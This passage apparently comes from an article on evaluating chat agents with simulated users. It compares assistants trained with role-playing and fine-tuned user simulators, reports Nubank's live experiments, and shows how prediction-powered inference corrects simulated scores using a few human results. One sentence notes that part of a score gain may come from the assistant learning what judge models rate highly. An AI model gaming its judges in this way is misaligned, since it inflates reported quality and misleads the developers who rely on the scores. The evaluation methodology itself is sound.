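| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
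| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing user made no detectable difference to people, although it had looked like a great success in simulation. The average score from the judges, on a scale from 0 to 100, depended on who played the user in the test:

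| Who played the user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Testing only with the role-playing user would have made the two trained assistants look equally good. With either fine-tuned user, their scores differed by almost ten points, and people could tell them apart too. Testing an agent with a simulated user it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy way to catch some false improvements, though not all. Even with the second fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the role-playing user gained about 12 points, an improvement that people didn't notice. Language models assigned these scores, so some of the gain may come from the assistant learning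 what those models rate highly.

Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing user more realistic, and tested the resulting assistants on tasks from real conversations, with other language models as judges. The assistant trained with the basic version beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Starting from real opening messages raised this to 60%, and adding personas raised it to 61%, but training with the fine-tuned user raised it to 68%. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no clear benefit, while using a larger one for the fine-tuned user raised the figure to 75%. People compared only the assistant trained with the basic version, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the effect of the personas.

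Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulated user, so luck in training may account for some of the differences. Participants judged replies to writing requests, not whether an agent's questions were worth answering. Fine-tuning the simulated user also required a large collection of real messages, which most companies with a new product don't have.

Even so, the results suggest caution about the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained to ask questions. The same kind of simulated user answered the agent's questions in training and in VagueBench's test, so the test shows that the agent learned to get information from that kind of user. The role-play-trained assistant also did well with the user it had trained with.

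#### Choosing between versions instead of training

Nubank used simulation to decide which versions of an agent were worth trying on customers. Alcobaça and colleagues report two live experiments in which some customers got the new agent and others the old one. In the first, a new card agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points. Its net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 36.7 points higher. Developers had used simulated conversations to revise this agent, but it also handled more kinds of request than the old one, so the gains can't all be attributed to simulation.

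The second experiment is easier to interpret. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with different models and settings, the developers replaced the model behind the agent with Qwen3.5-122B and kept the agent's job the same. In simulation, the new model had gathered information from customers better than the old one but failed far more often at looking up the status of a card. The developers worked on that weakness before the live test, in which the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

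Neither experiment included a version that Nubank had rejected after simulation, so some of the rejected versions might have done just as well. Still, the live tests protected Nubank from the main danger of relying on simulation. If the simulated results had led the company to choose a bad agent, it would have found out from a limited number of real customers before releasing the agent to everyone.

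### Correcting a simulated score with a few people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing agents on many tasks with simulated users and then having people complete a smaller set. Researchers can also use the human results to correct the simulated score, using the method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines many predictions with a few real measurements. The method gives valid confidence intervals however bad the predictions are, and narrower ones when the predictions are good.

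Suppose an agent that answers questions about salaries succeeds on 75% of 1,000 tasks with a simulated user. On another 100 tasks, the developer runs it once with the simulated user and once with a person, and it succeeds on 76% and 65% respectively. The simulated user was 11 points too generous on those 100 tasks. Taking 11 points off the larger result gives 64%:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j - g_j) = 0.75 + (0.65 - 0.76) = 0.64$$

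Here g is the agent's result on a task with the simulated user, and z is its result with a person. Each is 1 for success and 0 for failure. N is the number of tasks run only with the simulated user (1,000), and n is the number run with both (100).

The developer could also have ignored the simulation and reported 65%. Neither method is biased, so the better one is the one with the smaller standard error. For the corrected estimate, this is

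$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000} + \frac{d - 0.11^2}{100}}$$

where d is the share of the 100 tasks on which the simulated user and the person got different results. The same totals of 76 and 65 successes are compatible with different values of d:

| Estimate | Only the simulated user succeeded | Only the person succeeded | Disagreement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, close agreement | 11 tasks | 0 tasks | 11% | 3.4 points |
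| Corrected, weaker agreement | 18 tasks | 7 tasks | 25% | 5.1 points |
| The 100 human results alone | – | – | – | 4.8 points |

If simulated and human results differ on 11% of tasks, the correction makes 100 human conversations as informative as about 195 alone. If they differ on 25%, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based only on the human results. In this example, the simulation stops reducing the number of human conversations needed when the results differ on about 22% of tasks. Adding more simulated tasks would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 tasks that people did. Even a million simulated tasks would reduce the standard error only to 3.1 points at 11% disagreement and 4.9 points at 25%.

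A developer can protect against weak agreement by giving the simulation less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j - \lambda g_j)$$

The estimate equals the original correction when λ is 1 and uses only the human results when λ is 0. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a good choice of λ it is at least as precise as the human results alone. In the case with 25% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.43, which lowers the standard error to 4.4 points. This is a small gain, equivalent to adding about 19 human conversations.

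The best λ is close to the slope of a line that predicts human results from simulated ones. In the medical study, the slopes for naming a condition were about zero, so a correction using those simulated patients would have given them almost no weight and relied almost entirely on data from people.

Close agreement on individual tasks may be too much to expect, because two people can get different results on the same task, as some of SimulatorArena's paired workers did. Running each task several times with the simulated user and using the average success as the prediction would reduce the randomness in the simulated results, but the differences between people would remain.

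The correction also depends on which tasks and people the developer chooses. The 100 tasks should be a random sample of the same kind of tasks as the other 1,000. If the developer deliberately includes more hard tasks than a random sample would, the calculation has to give them less weight. The people should resemble the agent's future users, since a correction based on confident speakers of Standard American English may be wrong for other users.

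Each agent needs its own human sample because a simulated user may overestimate one agent's score by 11 points and another's by only 3. If two agents' scores each have a standard error of 3.4 points and the samples are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the developer could easily miss a real five-point lead. Training an agent further with the simulated user makes the old correction unreliable, so the developer has to test the new version with people again.
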